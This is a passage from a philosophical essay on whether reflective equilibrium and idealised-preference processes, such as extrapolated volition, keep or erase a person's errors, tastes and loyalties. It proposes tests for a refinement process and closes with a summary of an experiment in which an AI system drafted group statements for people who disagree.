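This causes trouble for anyone who wants to rank all lives by people's extended preferences. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer world W to world Z for themselves, but everyone would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W, and would rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. If the ranking must fit both what each person wants for themselves and the preferences everyone shares, it is circular, because Olga in W is better off than Olga in Z, who is better off than Neil in W, who is better off than Neil in Z, who is better off than Olga in W.

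The circle cannot arise if every rational person must accept Olga's ranking of her own possible lives and Neil's ranking of his. But Greaves and Lederman think each way of dealing with this requirement has a serious drawback. Without the requirement, a ranking built from extended preferences will sometimes contradict what a person wants for her own life, even when she is rational and well informed.

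One could instead stipulate that rational people never go against the facts about which life is better, but may disagree where there is no such fact. People would then accept each other's rankings of their own lives. But whenever two rational people had opposite preferences between Mira's life and Tomas's, neither life could be better, and the two couldn't be equally good either. In a large population, somebody will disagree about almost any pair of lives. A single rational person who thought education was bad for people could prevent us from saying that an educated person was better off than an uneducated one.

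The remaining option is to stipulate that rational people's preferences match those facts exactly, so that all rational people agree. Greaves and Lederman point out that what Robert would prefer under ideal conditions could then depend on whether Sarah existed, even if he didn't care about her at all, because he would count as rational only if he agreed with her idealised preferences. The definition is also circular, since a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational if they prefer the better life. And making everyone agree would probably change some people's fundamental values. The objector complains about this kind of convergence, since it follows from how someone has defined rationality and may make people lose what they cared about most.

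*Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) argues that combining people's differing extended preferences into a single ranking runs into a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few plausible conditions at once. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two alternatives should depend only on how people rank those two.

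None of this undermines the simpler reply about Mira and Tomas. "Let each live by her own tastes" only requires Tomas to leave Mira in peace, as Quinn leaves Petra to order her dinner. He doesn't have to prefer quiet when he imagines being Mira, or know which of them is better off. The more ambitious idea was to turn *all* of a person's particulars into facts for a shared principle to take into account. That fails because Olga's belief in the value of knowledge is partly a standard by which she judges lives, including lives in which she wouldn't believe in it.

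### Convictions about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, which concern what the person herself will have, from *external* preferences, which concern what other people will have. Mira's wish for a quiet home is personal. If she also believed that nobody should live with constant noise, because it dulls the mind, that would be an external preference. The shared rule gives her a quiet home, but it would not satisfy this external preference, because Tomas still plays music in his home.

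A complete record of everyone's views could include Mira's conviction word for word, so no information about it would be missing, but nobody would act on it. A large house in the country would satisfy her taste for quiet without affecting Tomas. Her conviction is about how Tomas lives, so no amount of space would satisfy it.

Leaving external preferences out is often right. Dworkin objected to counting them when adding up what people want, because a person's share would then depend on how much other people respected her or liked her way of life. If many of Tomas's neighbours wanted newcomers to town to have worse housing, counting this wish would give the newcomers worse housing because they were unpopular. But the belief that no child should go hungry is also about other people. Someone who holds it wants hungry children to be fed, so being allowed to feed her own doesn't satisfy her.

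Theories that define a person's good by her preferences leave out many such wishes for a different reason. Greaves and Lederman explain that someone may want to give to charity even if doing so makes her no better off, so these theories count only self-regarding preferences. Greaves and Lederman admit that it is hard to say exactly which preferences those are. Whatever the answer, these theories are about Mira's well-being, and some of what she values has nothing to do with that.

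A rule can't avoid the problem by following everyone's convictions as well as their tastes. If one person believes that all children should have a religious education and another believes that none should, no rule can satisfy both. Some people must therefore give up more than others to accept "let each live by her own tastes". Tomas gives up nothing, because he only wants to play his music, but Mira would have to abandon her conviction about noise or stop expecting anyone else to live by it. That part of her starting view would have changed before anyone applied the rule, so the rule can't preserve it. She may have good reasons for the change, but that depends on how she came to make it.

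### Loyalties

Neither Mira nor Tomas thinks of their loyalty as a taste, and Dworkin's distinction doesn't help much. Mira's promise to her mother is about what she does with her own house, which makes it look personal, but she doesn't keep the house for her own enjoyment. Tomas's debt to his home town is also about his own conduct, though he wants to honor it for the sake of other people.

Under the rule "let each live by her own tastes", Mira may keep the house, as her loyalty requires, for as long as she wants to. But if her loyalty fades during her reflection and she sells, nothing has gone wrong under that rule, because she has still done what she wanted. Mira as she is now would say that she had broken her promise. She believes the promise binds her whether or not she still cares about it, whereas she would happily give up quiet if she came to love music.

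Greaves and Lederman note that theories based on preferences give no good answer about which preferences count when a person's fundamental preferences change during her life. They avoid the question by assuming that each person's preferences stay the same. We can't assume this of a refinement process, because its purpose is to change preferences where they need changing.

A different shared principle would serve Mira better. Suppose she and Tomas both come to believe that people should keep their promises, including promises to the dead. Mira made such a promise, and that remains true however she comes to feel. So although the principle doesn't mention her house or her mother, it requires her, but not Tomas, to keep the house. Her loyalty would still be an obligation, as she believed it was.

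This works only if their reflection leads to such a principle, and it doesn't help Tomas. He never promised the town anything. It paid for his schooling when he was a child with no say in it, and many people doubt that anyone has to repay a benefit he didn't ask for. If the shared principles include no duty to repay such benefits, Tomas is still free to go home and work there, just as he is free to play his music. But he believed the town had a claim on him, and those principles would give it none.

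## Which parts of a starting view should survive reflection?

If reflection leads Tomas to believe that he owes his home town nothing, he may have corrected a mistake or lost something he should have kept. According to Premise 3, a process that discards people's particulars doesn't refine their own values, so any such loss is a fault. But the best-known critics of reflective equilibrium would have worried more if he had gone on believing that he owed the town something, because he probably picked up that belief as a child from people who stood to benefit from it.

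### Prejudice in, prejudice out

Peter Singer made this complaint in 1974, three years after Rawls's book appeared. Rawls tests moral theories against considered judgments, and Singer asked why anyone should trust those judgments. As Weissbord recounts in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, Singer suggested assuming instead that our moral intuitions probably come from abandoned religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. R. M. Hare added that Rawls had tailored his theory to his own intuitions at every point, so their agreement was no surprise. Richard Brandt thought a firm moral conviction had no better status than fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. He wanted people to step outside their tradition and work out which parts of it they could still justify.

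Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett used the example of the gambler's fallacy. Many people think that when a roulette wheel has landed on red several times in a row, black is more likely on the next spin. A gambler could also adopt a general principle to that effect. His principle and his judgments would fit together, and a defender of reflective equilibrium would apparently have to call him justified.

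Setting aside weakly held judgments, as Rawls allowed, wouldn't solve this, because people are often confident of their prejudices. It can also decide the outcome by itself. In an example from Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a person considers ten cases and two rival principles, P and Q. She weakly accepts what P implies about all ten cases and is certain of what Q implies about one of them. If she leaves out every weakly held judgment, Q wins, although P fits far more of what she thinks. Her one certainty might deserve to outweigh the ten weaker judgments, but she can't weigh them against it if she has already left them out.

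In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) would let problematic judgments into the starting view and rely on reflection to remove them. They reply to Stich and Nisbett that no method can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones, and that it's enough if the method pushes people to find and correct their mistakes. In wide reflective equilibrium, the gambler's principle has to fit with everything else he has reason to accept, including probability theory, which contradicts it. If he can't reconcile them, he never reaches equilibrium, and the method doesn't justify his principle.

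Defenders can give Singer much the same answer. He later argued that people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to diverting a trolley because our ancestors evolved strong emotional responses to killing at close range. He thought it made no moral difference how long a way of killing had been possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who finds this convincing can include it in her reflection and revise her judgment about the footbridge.

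Singer partly accepted this. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, quotes him as saying in 2005 that he did not object to a version of reflective equilibrium wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. But he thought a method that wide would no longer be distinctive, because it would include every other way of doing ethics. Schmidt replies that it would still exclude any approach that treats some beliefs as beyond question.

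So reflective equilibrium doesn't have to preserve a person's prejudices, but it still might. Probability theory helps the gambler only if he trusts it more than his hunches. Knight would also require people to look for experiences that could offset the biases of their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women, which could teach him something he couldn't learn by rearranging his existing judgments. But he has to suspect that he is biased before he'll look for such experiences.

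### Can a process keep both too much and too little?

Singer would accept reflective equilibrium if it could overturn everything a person ordinarily believes, which is what the objector fears. A process that kept all of Mira's view would correct nothing. If it kept none of it, it would have replaced her view, and it would be odd to call the result a refinement. Changing how much of a starting view the process keeps can satisfy one of these critics only by giving the other more to object to.

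Yet both criticisms can be true of the same process if it keeps the wrong things. The chains of students who learned about bars came close to this, mostly losing what the first student had seen but keeping a bias the students shared.

Reflection could have a similar effect because prejudices are often more systematic than loyalties. Suppose Mira distrusts newcomers to her town. She thinks shopkeepers should watch them, landlords should ask them for larger deposits, employers should check their references twice, and courts should be slow to take their word. The principle that newcomers are less trustworthy covers all four judgments. Her promise to her mother supports only one judgment, about one house. If she looks for a few principles that cover as many of her judgments as possible, she may keep the prejudice and decide the promise isn't worth a principle of its own.

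The facts would help here, because Mira can check whether newcomers are less honest than other people. They would help less if she simply cared less about newcomers. Her judgment about the promise would also be more likely to survive if she had many other views about promises, because a general principle could then cover them all. Whether reflection keeps the wrong judgments therefore depends on what else a person believes. But a preference for tidy theories favours large groups of related judgments over isolated ones, whether or not the judgments are sound.

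### Why a final view should respect earlier ones

Defenders of reflective equilibrium have their own reason to limit what reflection may discard. Beisbart and Brun point out that without a limit, a person could reach equilibrium by choosing any theory she liked and changing all her judgments to match. Suppose Mira adopted the theory that the right act is always the one that takes the least time. The theory is simple and covers every case, and if she gave up every judgment that conflicted with it, her views would be coherent but absurd.

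Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, say that such a person has changed the subject. If a theory approved of racist discrimination and of hurting people for fun, we would conclude that it wasn't a moral theory rather than revise our moral views to fit it. They give a similar example from logic, Arthur Prior's connective "tonk", whose rules allow anyone to infer any sentence from any other. A theory that accepts tonk isn't a theory of valid inference, because not every sentence validly follows from every other.

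Baumberger and Brun therefore require a final view to *respect* the commitments a person brought to it, an idea they develop from Elgin's work. A person may give up any number of these commitments, as long as she can explain the changes in a way that makes it plausible that her view is still about the same subject. She might show what misled her, point out that she was never very sure, or say that a large gain in simplicity or precision was worth the loss of a few judgments. Elgin adds that the new view should show why the old commitments seemed as reasonable as they did. Mira could do this for her belief about the hospital if she found out that a private clinic with a similar name had turned her neighbour away.

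This gives the objector only limited help, because the commitments that keep a person on the subject are mostly ones that everyone shares. Beisbart and Brun say that a theory on which promises have no force could hardly be about promises. But a theory on which promises to the dead don't bind the living is still about promises. Mira and Tomas could both explain every change they made and still lose everything that distinguished them. If simplicity can justify giving up a commitment, the requirement may not stop a person from dropping a difficult value just because the rest of her view is easier to organise without it.

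Baumberger and Brun want to explain how people come to understand a subject, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone's view remains distinctive. The objector needs a stronger requirement than theirs and has to find a different reason for it.

### The first commitments or the latest?

People form new commitments as they reflect, so we also have to ask which of these a final view should respect. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, faithfulness depends only on the commitments a person starts with. Baumberger and Brun also count those she acquires along the way through observation, memory, testimony or further thought. They exclude any that she adopts only because her new theory implies them, since the theory could otherwise gain support from its own implications. For example, Mira could adopt a theory on which promises to the dead don't bind, infer that her own promise doesn't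 bind her, and then count that conclusion as a conviction the theory respects.

If each stage of reflection had to respect only the previous stage, small changes could add up. Suppose that at each stage Mira gives up one in twenty of her remaining original commitments, with a decent explanation every time. After fifty stages, she has only about 8% of them left. She might never have agreed to so large a change at the start, even though no single stage would have alarmed her.

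Giving priority to the first commitments has drawbacks too. Knight agrees with DePaul that these commitments deserve no special authority. He thinks people who merely tidy up their initial judgments assume that they knew as much about morality at the start as they ever will. It is also hard to say when a person's starting point was. Mira had moral views when she was eight, and nobody thinks those should bind her now.

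Which commitments should survive depends largely on why continuity matters. If a person's commitments matter as evidence about what is right, she should rely most on the best-informed ones, which will often be the latest. But if they matter because she should be able to recognise the final view as her own, the commitments she holds when deciding whether to trust a process deserve special weight, because she needs a reason to go ahead before she can appeal to anything the process will teach her.

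### A better-informed stranger

Explaining a change to someone works only if she can follow the explanation. This is a problem for theories that appeal to an idealised version of a person, such as Railton's informed adviser or Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Some critics argue that the idealised version would know so much that it would no longer be the same person in the relevant sense.

Part of the difficulty is that a person may have to live a certain kind of life to know what it is like. A nun can read about gambling but might not understand its appeal until she had spent years as a gambler, and by then she might no longer understand the appeal of the convent. If she lived one life after the other, each would affect how she saw the next, but if she forgot each life before she began another, she couldn't compare them.

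One writer who is drawn to these theories imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. It can't explain to him what is good about them, and it tells him creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. He knows he would agree with it if he became like it, but that doesn't settle whether it is right.

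He also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that tends to turn its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but she will regard it as an insight afterward. More information can't settle which view is right, because her earlier and later selves disagree about whether taking in *this* information would improve or corrupt her.

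She could appeal to her own standards for good reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed. But she may have conflicting wishes about what kind of person to be, and it isn't obvious why these wishes should overrule everything else she cares about. She could instead let her improved self choose the standards, but almost any process could produce a self that approves of it. For example, if the novel makes her an egoist, she will probably be glad she read it.

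### What is left when the errors are gone?

Economists who study irrational choices have a related problem, which is that when people make mistakes, their choices don't always show what they prefer. One response, called *preference purification*, is to work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes and treat this as her true preference. Critics object that this assumes there is a fully rational person inside each of us, with coherent preferences that our errors merely hide.

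Fred and the two boxes fit this assumption. Without his false belief about where the diamond is, he would clearly prefer box B. But suppose Tomas takes cake or fruit at a café depending on which is at the front of the counter. He knows how both taste and what they do to his health. The position of the food shouldn't matter, but once we discount its influence, we still don't know which he prefers. He may not have a preference that is independent of how the café arranges its counter. Something similar may be true of the people who chose between job offers in the experiments by Simon and colleagues.

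If a refinement process has to return a coherent view and Mira doesn't have one beneath her errors, the process must fill the gaps. Suppose it resolves every unsettled question in favour of the simplest rule. Mira and Tomas will then get the same answer wherever they are both undecided. Neither loses a view, but the process adds one that came from neither of them. Premise 3 is about a process taking too much away, whereas this case is closer to the suspicion that the procedure supplies the answer itself.

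Defenders of idealisation can reply that a process needn't fill every gap. It could report that Tomas has no settled preference between cake and fruit. If different ways of idealising Mira lead to different views, those views may still overlap a good deal. Perhaps none of her possible idealised selves would want to torture cats, which would be useful guidance even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

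They can also point out that a stranger may still be right. An eight-year-old would be baffled by many of the concerns she will have as an adult, such as wanting to spend an evening talking about politics, but this doesn't show that growing up corrupts her. However, an adult can usually remember being eight and explain at least some of the changes, whereas the galaxy-sized adviser can't explain what it wants at all. So a person could reasonably prefer a more modest idealisation that she can follow step by step, even if a more radical one might teach her more.

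### When to defer to a later self

A person has some reason to trust her later self, who will have had longer to think. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) asks how the beliefs she expects to have later should affect what she believes now. He compares the later self to a weather forecaster. If you trust the forecaster's judgment and know nothing relevant that she doesn't, you should adopt her probability of rain. But if she puts the chance of rain at 5% and you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a *guru*.

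He proposes that people who trust their future judgment should treat their future selves as gurus. Let *P* be a person's present probabilities, *P*′ the probabilities she may have at a later time, and *X* what she knows now but will no longer know then. For any claim *H*,

*P*(*H* | she will have *P*′) = *P*′(*H* | *X*)

In Elga's example, Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to forget this within a year. He can trust his future judgment completely without doubting now that he had sushi, because his future self would believe it too if he still remembered the meal.

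The same reasoning applies to Mira's promise. Suppose she expects that in thirty years she will think there is only a 30% chance that her mother really cared about keeping the house. She now remembers a conversation that would have been twenty times as likely if her mother cared as if she didn't. With that memory, her later self would raise the 30% to about 90%, so Mira should be about 90% confident now.

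Elga treats poor judgment separately from lost information. A man who expects to be drunk at midnight, and to feel sure that he can drive safely, shouldn't treat that confidence as evidence that he will be able to. Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If your forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad.

His principle is about beliefs, but it suggests how a person might treat changes in her values. If Mira learns that she will one day stop caring about the promise, she can ask why. If her later self has forgotten what the house meant to her mother, and would care again if someone reminded her, Mira has no reason to defer to that later self. If her later self remembers this but has found a good argument that such promises don't bind, Mira has some reason to listen. The difference matters especially for values that,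 as Armstrong warned, may not return once someone drops them.

The comparison with a forecaster fails if Mira's later self remembers everything, has no new argument, and no longer cares. We can check a forecaster's judgment against the weather, but we have no comparable record for values unless there are moral facts and we have some independent way of finding them out. Mira could treat her later indifference as a sign that something has gone wrong. But she would then be judging her later values by her present ones, and Brandt could accuse her of protecting a prejudice.

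### Errors, tastes and loyalties

Factual errors should not survive reflection. Mira loses nothing she has reason to want when she stops believing that the hospital turns away patients who cannot pay, so premise 3 is false if it applies to errors. A few people might object because they would rather keep a comforting illusion than know the truth. People disagree more about which moral judgments count as errors. Singer would include many intuitions that evolution can explain. Someone who trusts those intuitions can answer that a belief isn't false just because we know where it came from. Mira should give up her distrust of newcomers if it depends on false claims about how honest they are. But if she simply cares less about them, facts alone won't show that she is mistaken, and persuading her will take a moral argument.

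Tastes should usually stay unless the person outgrows them. Mira's love of quiet doesn't conflict with any standard she holds, and she would gain nothing if a process replaced it with a love of music. A taste for cruelty is different because it concerns what happens to other people, and some who have it wish they didn't. Brandt would question more tastes, since he thought rational desires were those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. By that standard, Mira might have to give up her love of quiet if it came only from a childhood fear of crowds.

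Philosophers disagree most about loyalties. DePaul and Knight would let Tomas give up his loyalty to the town if reflection convinced him to, however central it had been to his earlier view. Elgin would let him drop it only if he had a reason to. Singer would presumably ask whether a sound moral theory supports it, and wouldn't count Tomas's conviction as evidence that it does.

A reasonable provisional rule is that a loyalty should survive unless the person finds a reason against that loyalty in particular. Tomas would have such a reason if he discovered that a distant charity had paid for his schooling, because he would have been mistaken about whom he owed. Mira would have one if she discovered that her mother had wanted to release her from the promise. Having neater principles without the loyalties wouldn't be a sufficient reason to give them up. Baumberger and Brun would reject this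 rule, because they allow a gain in simplicity to outweigh a few commitments. Singer would also reject it, because it protects loyalties that people may have acquired by accident and that may be unfair to everyone else.

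## How can one test whether a process keeps what it should?

Suppose someone offers Mira a refinement process. It might be a long course of reading and argument, or a machine that works out what she would want after such a course. She hopes it will correct her mistake about the hospital, but she doesn't want it to discard her promise just to make her principles neater. Six tests could help her decide whether to trust it. They are easiest to explain if we imagine that she can run the process as often as she likes, on any starting view, starting afresh each time. Nobody can do this with human reflection, so people can carry out only some of the tests today.

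### Does any change of input change the output?

One could run the process on many different views and see whether the output ever changes. If it never does, the process discards everything that distinguishes one person's view from another's. That is a serious fault in a procedure meant to refine a person's whole outlook, though not in one for checking sums, which should give everybody the same answer. For this test, the output has to include what people would go on to want and do, as well as the principles they share.

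If chance plays a part, she needs several runs from each starting view so that she can compare how often each output occurs. Two of the chains of language learners could end with different languages by chance, long after the first speaker's language had stopped affecting the result.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow similarly required that a voting rule not be *imposed*. He called a rule imposed if, for some pair of options, it ranks one at least as high as the other whatever the voters prefer. For example, a town's voting rule would be imposed if it never ranked a new park above a new road, even when every resident preferred the park.

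Arrow's condition is stricter than the constant-output test because it applies to each pair separately. Process D gives everyone the same taste but leaves their errors and loyalties alone, so its output still varies and it passes the constant-output test. But if D makes everyone love music, nobody can come out of it preferring quiet, whatever they preferred before. D would therefore fail a version of Arrow's condition for single questions. Process B, which corrects only the error, would fail too, because nobody comes out of it believing the falsehood about the hospital. Arrow didn't face this difficulty because he took people's preferences as given and didn't try to correct them.

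Passing the constant-output test proves very little. A process passes if a single strange starting view leads to a different result, even if no real person holds that view. Arrow's condition is similarly weak. A dictatorship satisfies it, because the social ranking changes whenever the dictator's preferences do, so Arrow needed a separate condition to rule out dictators.

### Does a sound view come back unchanged?

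Suppose Mira has already checked the hospital's records and knows that it treats patients who cannot pay. Her remaining views are consistent with one another. A process that only removes mistakes should leave her views unchanged. If the process changes any of them, it does more than remove mistakes.

The model by Beisbart and colleagues can fail this test. The person in the trolley example started with three judgments that don't contradict one another, but when the model gave more weight to systematicity than to faithfulness, it reversed her judgment that a bystander may divert the trolley.

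A defender could answer that three separate judgments aren't a coherent view until some principle explains them. This is reasonable, but the defender can't answer every failed test this way. If a view counted as coherent only when the process left it unchanged, every process would pass. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as coherent before she runs the test.

For the same reason, she can't test the process just by feeding it its own output. Process A gives everyone the same final view, so it leaves that view unchanged in anyone who already holds it. The view is a fixed point, even though it doesn't depend on who goes through the process.

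A process that passes may still handle everyone else's views badly. Few people have views that are both consistent and well informed, and a process could return those views unchanged while giving everyone else a stock answer. A process might also pass because it never changes anything, like process C.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more informative test is to change one feature of the input, keep the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. If Mira had loved music, the process should have returned a person who loves music. If she had never believed the falsehood about the hospital, the output should have been the same, because the process should have removed that belief anyway. So changing a taste should change the output, but changing an error should not. For now, we can assume that changing a loyalty should also change the output.

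The table shows how processes A to D do on the first three tests. A view is well informed here if it doesn't include the false belief about the hospital.

| Process | Does the output ever change? | Does a well-informed view come back unchanged? | Change the error | Change the taste | Change the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same final view for everyone | No (fail) | At most one of the four does (fail) | Still (pass) | Still (fail) | Still (fail) |
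| B: corrects the error | Yes (pass) | Always (pass) | Still (pass) | Moves (pass) | Moves (pass) |
| C: changes nothing | Yes (pass) | Always (pass) | Moves (fail) | Moves (pass) | Moves (pass) |
| D: same taste for everyone | Yes (pass) | Only if the person already has that taste (fail) | Moves (fail) | Still (fail) | Moves (pass) |

B and D keep the same number of bits, so the plain bit count doesn't distinguish them. The single-change test does, because B's result changes with a person's taste but not with her error, while D does the opposite. This test also distinguishes B from C, which the first two tests do not.

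But the tester has to check what the output changes to as well as whether it changes. A process that made everyone who loves quiet love music instead, and vice versa, would still give a different output whenever the taste changed. A process that made everyone believe the falsehood about the hospital would give the same output when she changed the error, just as B does. Both processes would fail the coherent-input test, so it is worth running that test as well as this one.

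In the trolley example, the single-change test shows that the person's judgment about the trolley had no influence on the result. The model would have reached the same view if she had started out thinking that the bystander must *not* divert the trolley. It handled her judgment as B handles a factual error, although nobody had shown her that it was mistaken. By contrast, the model would have reached a different view if she had started out thinking that the judge may frame the innocent man.

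A feature may also matter only in combination with others. For example, a process might preserve a love of quiet only in people who feel bound by a promise. With three yes-or-no features, a tester could check every pair of views that differ in exactly one feature, since there are only twelve. With 100 features there are about 6 × 10³¹ such pairs, so she could check only a sample.

The size of the change to the input matters too. If a process has two basins of attraction, a small change affects the outcome only for someone who starts near the boundary between them. A tester who tried only small changes would usually conclude that the input didn't matter.

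### Putting in a mind without Mira's views

Another test is to run the process on a mind that has nothing in common with Mira, such as a blank, random or very simple one. If that mind ends up with Mira's final view, the process could have produced that view without her. The commenter who asked about the extrapolated volition of a roundworm came close to proposing this test.

Some overlap is harmless, because a blank mind that reads the hospital's records should come to agree with Mira about the hospital. The test matters for the parts of the output that are supposed to come from the person, such as her tastes and perhaps her loyalties.

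A match between one person's result and the blank mind's doesn't prove that the process ignored her original taste. Suppose a process keeps whatever taste a person has and gives a love of music to anyone who has none. The blank mind and Tomas, who already loves music, would both come out loving music, but Mira would come out loving quiet. The tester should therefore compare the blank mind with several people, or change Tomas's taste and see whether the result changes. If everyone matches the blank mind, the result comes from the process and not from their original tastes.

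The trolley example does fairly well on this test. If a person starts with no views and the model has to choose at least one principle, it selects one that implies nothing beyond itself, since she has no judgments for a broader principle to explain. Four such principles tie, and the model picks one at random. She might end up believing only that the judge must not frame the innocent man, and never reaches the broad principle that covers every case. So the person who did reach that principle must have done so partly because of the judgments she started with.

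Random starting views provide a baseline. If 90% of them led to the conclusion that promises to the dead don't bind, we would learn little about Mira from seeing her views lead there too. If only 2% did, her own views probably had more influence on her conclusion.

A process can pass this test and still erase the differences between people. It might be unable to work on a blank mind, or on a worm that has no wishes about its own reflection, yet lead every adult human to the same view. In that case, a different output for the worm would not reassure Mira and Tomas.

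### Same person, different process

One can also keep the input fixed and vary the process. Mira could hear the arguments about promises before the arguments about property, or after them. If her final view depends on which she heard first, part of it comes from the arbitrary order of the arguments. Even ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the tester would have to sample them.

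Changing the rules of revision is different because some rules may be better than others. In the trolley example, one set of weights reverses the person's judgment and another preserves it. This difference is no objection to the first set if there is a good argument for using it. Without such an argument, telling her that reflection showed her judgment to be wrong would be misleading, because an equally defensible form of reflection would have kept it.

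When different versions of the process disagree, the tester can still look for where they agree. If Mira gives up her belief about the hospital in every version but gives up her promise in only half of them, she can accept the correction to her belief and remain undecided about the promise.

Stability across versions is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the process takes proper account of the person. Process A would return the same view in any order of arguments, because its result doesn't depend on the arguments or on her. This test should therefore be used together with the single-change test. The result of a good process should depend on the features of the person that ought to count, and not on arbitrary features of the route.

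### A reason for each loss

The remaining test requires looking inside the process. The tester lists everything Mira believed or cared about at the start and checks what is missing at the end. For each missing item, the tester asks whether Mira had a reason to give it up, and whether she accepted that reason *before* giving it up.

| What Mira dropped | Why she dropped it | Did she accept the reason beforehand? |
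|---|---|---|
| Belief that the hospital turns away poor patients | The hospital's records contradict it | Yes, she already trusted such records |
| Distrust of newcomers | It rested on false claims about their honesty | Yes, she already thought distrust should rest on facts |
| Promise about the house | A theory without it is simpler | No, she accepted this only after adopting the theory |

The timing matters because a new view can supply the justification for adopting it. Once Mira has adopted a theory on which promises to the dead aren't binding, she will regard her promise as a mistake. But while Fred still wanted to kill Steve, he already believed that hatred never justifies killing.

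A loss without a prior reason may result from forgetting, social pressure or the procedure's bias toward simple theories. Mira may also have a good reason for it that she can't put into words. The tester therefore learns from a failure where to look, but not whether the loss was a mistake.

A complete list of reasons isn't enough for a pass either. People invent reasons after the fact, as the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study may have done. Asking Mira to write down her standards beforehand would make this harder. The tester should also compare the last reasons with the first standards, because small changes could add up, and list what the process has added, in case it has filled gaps in Mira's view.

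### Who decides what should survive?

The single-change test depends on the assumption that errors should go and that tastes and loyalties should stay, but it can't justify that assumption. Each of the three features could be kept or discarded, so there are eight possible lists of what should survive. Process A would pass the test for someone who thought nothing should survive, and process C would pass for someone who thought everything should. Even D would pass for someone who wanted to keep errors and loyalties but remove differences of taste.

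A test can show that a process is insensitive to Tomas's loyalty to his town, but someone will always have to judge whether it should be. Singer and Elgin would probably disagree about this, and running the process more times would not reduce their disagreement. Armstrong's idea of requiring final values to be about as complex as human values wouldn't settle it either, because it doesn't specify which complex values to keep.

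People can still learn something without agreeing on the whole list. Nearly everyone would agree that Mira's mistake about the hospital should go and that her love of quiet may stay, which is enough to reject A, C and D. The disagreement about loyalties affects only the choice between B and a variant of B that also drops loyalties. A tester could run the single-change test once, publish which features affect the output, and let people with different lists draw their own conclusions.

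She could also ask Mira for a list of what to protect. This would respect Mira's standards and would probably work well for tastes. But Mira might list her distrust of newcomers because she takes it for common sense, and leave out something she values so much that she has never thought about losing it.

### Which Mira should judge?

Mira's list would change during the process, so someone has to decide whether her starting self, her final self, or both should judge the result.

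The starting self knows what she cares about now and would notice if the promise were missing. But she may reject a good change because she hasn't yet heard the argument for it, as the gambler might reject probability theory. She may also approve a bad change because she doesn't notice it. For example, a short statement of principles could look acceptable to her even though it never mentions the house.

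The final self has heard all the arguments, but her approval is close to automatic because, as Armstrong pointed out, she stops reflecting only once she is satisfied. Everyone who went through process A might therefore be delighted with it. The final self's disapproval would be more informative, because if she regrets the result, the process has failed by the standards she acquired through it. But she might feel that regret only because she misses her old certainties.

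Requiring both the earlier and later selves to approve would protect an altruist from the novel that turns its readers into egoists, since she would refuse to read it. It would also block any real improvement that she can't appreciate in advance. The two selves can also share a mistake. If Mira distrusts newcomers both before and after the process, neither self will see a problem.

A middle course is to let the final self explain the changes to a fresh copy of the starting self. If the explanation convinces the copy, Mira has some evidence for the changes beyond the final self's own word. But a much cleverer self might convince her of anything, so the tester should also have the final self argue for the opposite conclusion to another fresh copy. If both copies are convinced, Mira's agreement is very weak evidence that the changes were right.

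One proposal for working out a person's values from her present preferences counts only the judgments she makes in ordinary situations because, as its defender observed, people can come to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances. The proposal therefore gives most of the authority to her starting self. A critic replied that many people have terrible standards for revising their views, and worried that an AI that followed those standards would make their mistakes permanent. This worry is hard to dismiss, but it is about which standards to use. Making her final self the judge would not remove it, because the same bad standards would have produced that self.

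### An experiment with group statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, measured whose input survives when an AI system drafts a statement for people who disagree. They tested the system, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. This process refines the opinions of a group rather than the values of one person.

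The participants usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used the predicted rankings to pick the statements shown to the group. The participants ranked these statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to write revised statements, which the participants then ranked.

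To measure the influence of minorities, Tessler and colleagues used software to turn each opinion and group statement into a long list of numbers, from which they placed it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinion would put a statement where it was. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

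Suppose the minority stands at 0 on this line and the majority at 10. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 7.1, and 0.36 puts it at 6.4. The revised statement is still closer to the majority, but the minority has pulled it further than its size alone would explain. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, and that the minority then objected.

A separate experiment with 245 participants came close to a single-change test. After writing critiques, the participants compared statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. They preferred that version's statements, but this result doesn't show how much the minority's critiques contributed to the improvement.

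The participants' own views moved in a different direction from the statements. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the set of participants. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't come to agree more. So minority critiques gained influence over the text while people on average shifted towards the majority. Someone who examined only the text would be misled about what happened to the minority's views.

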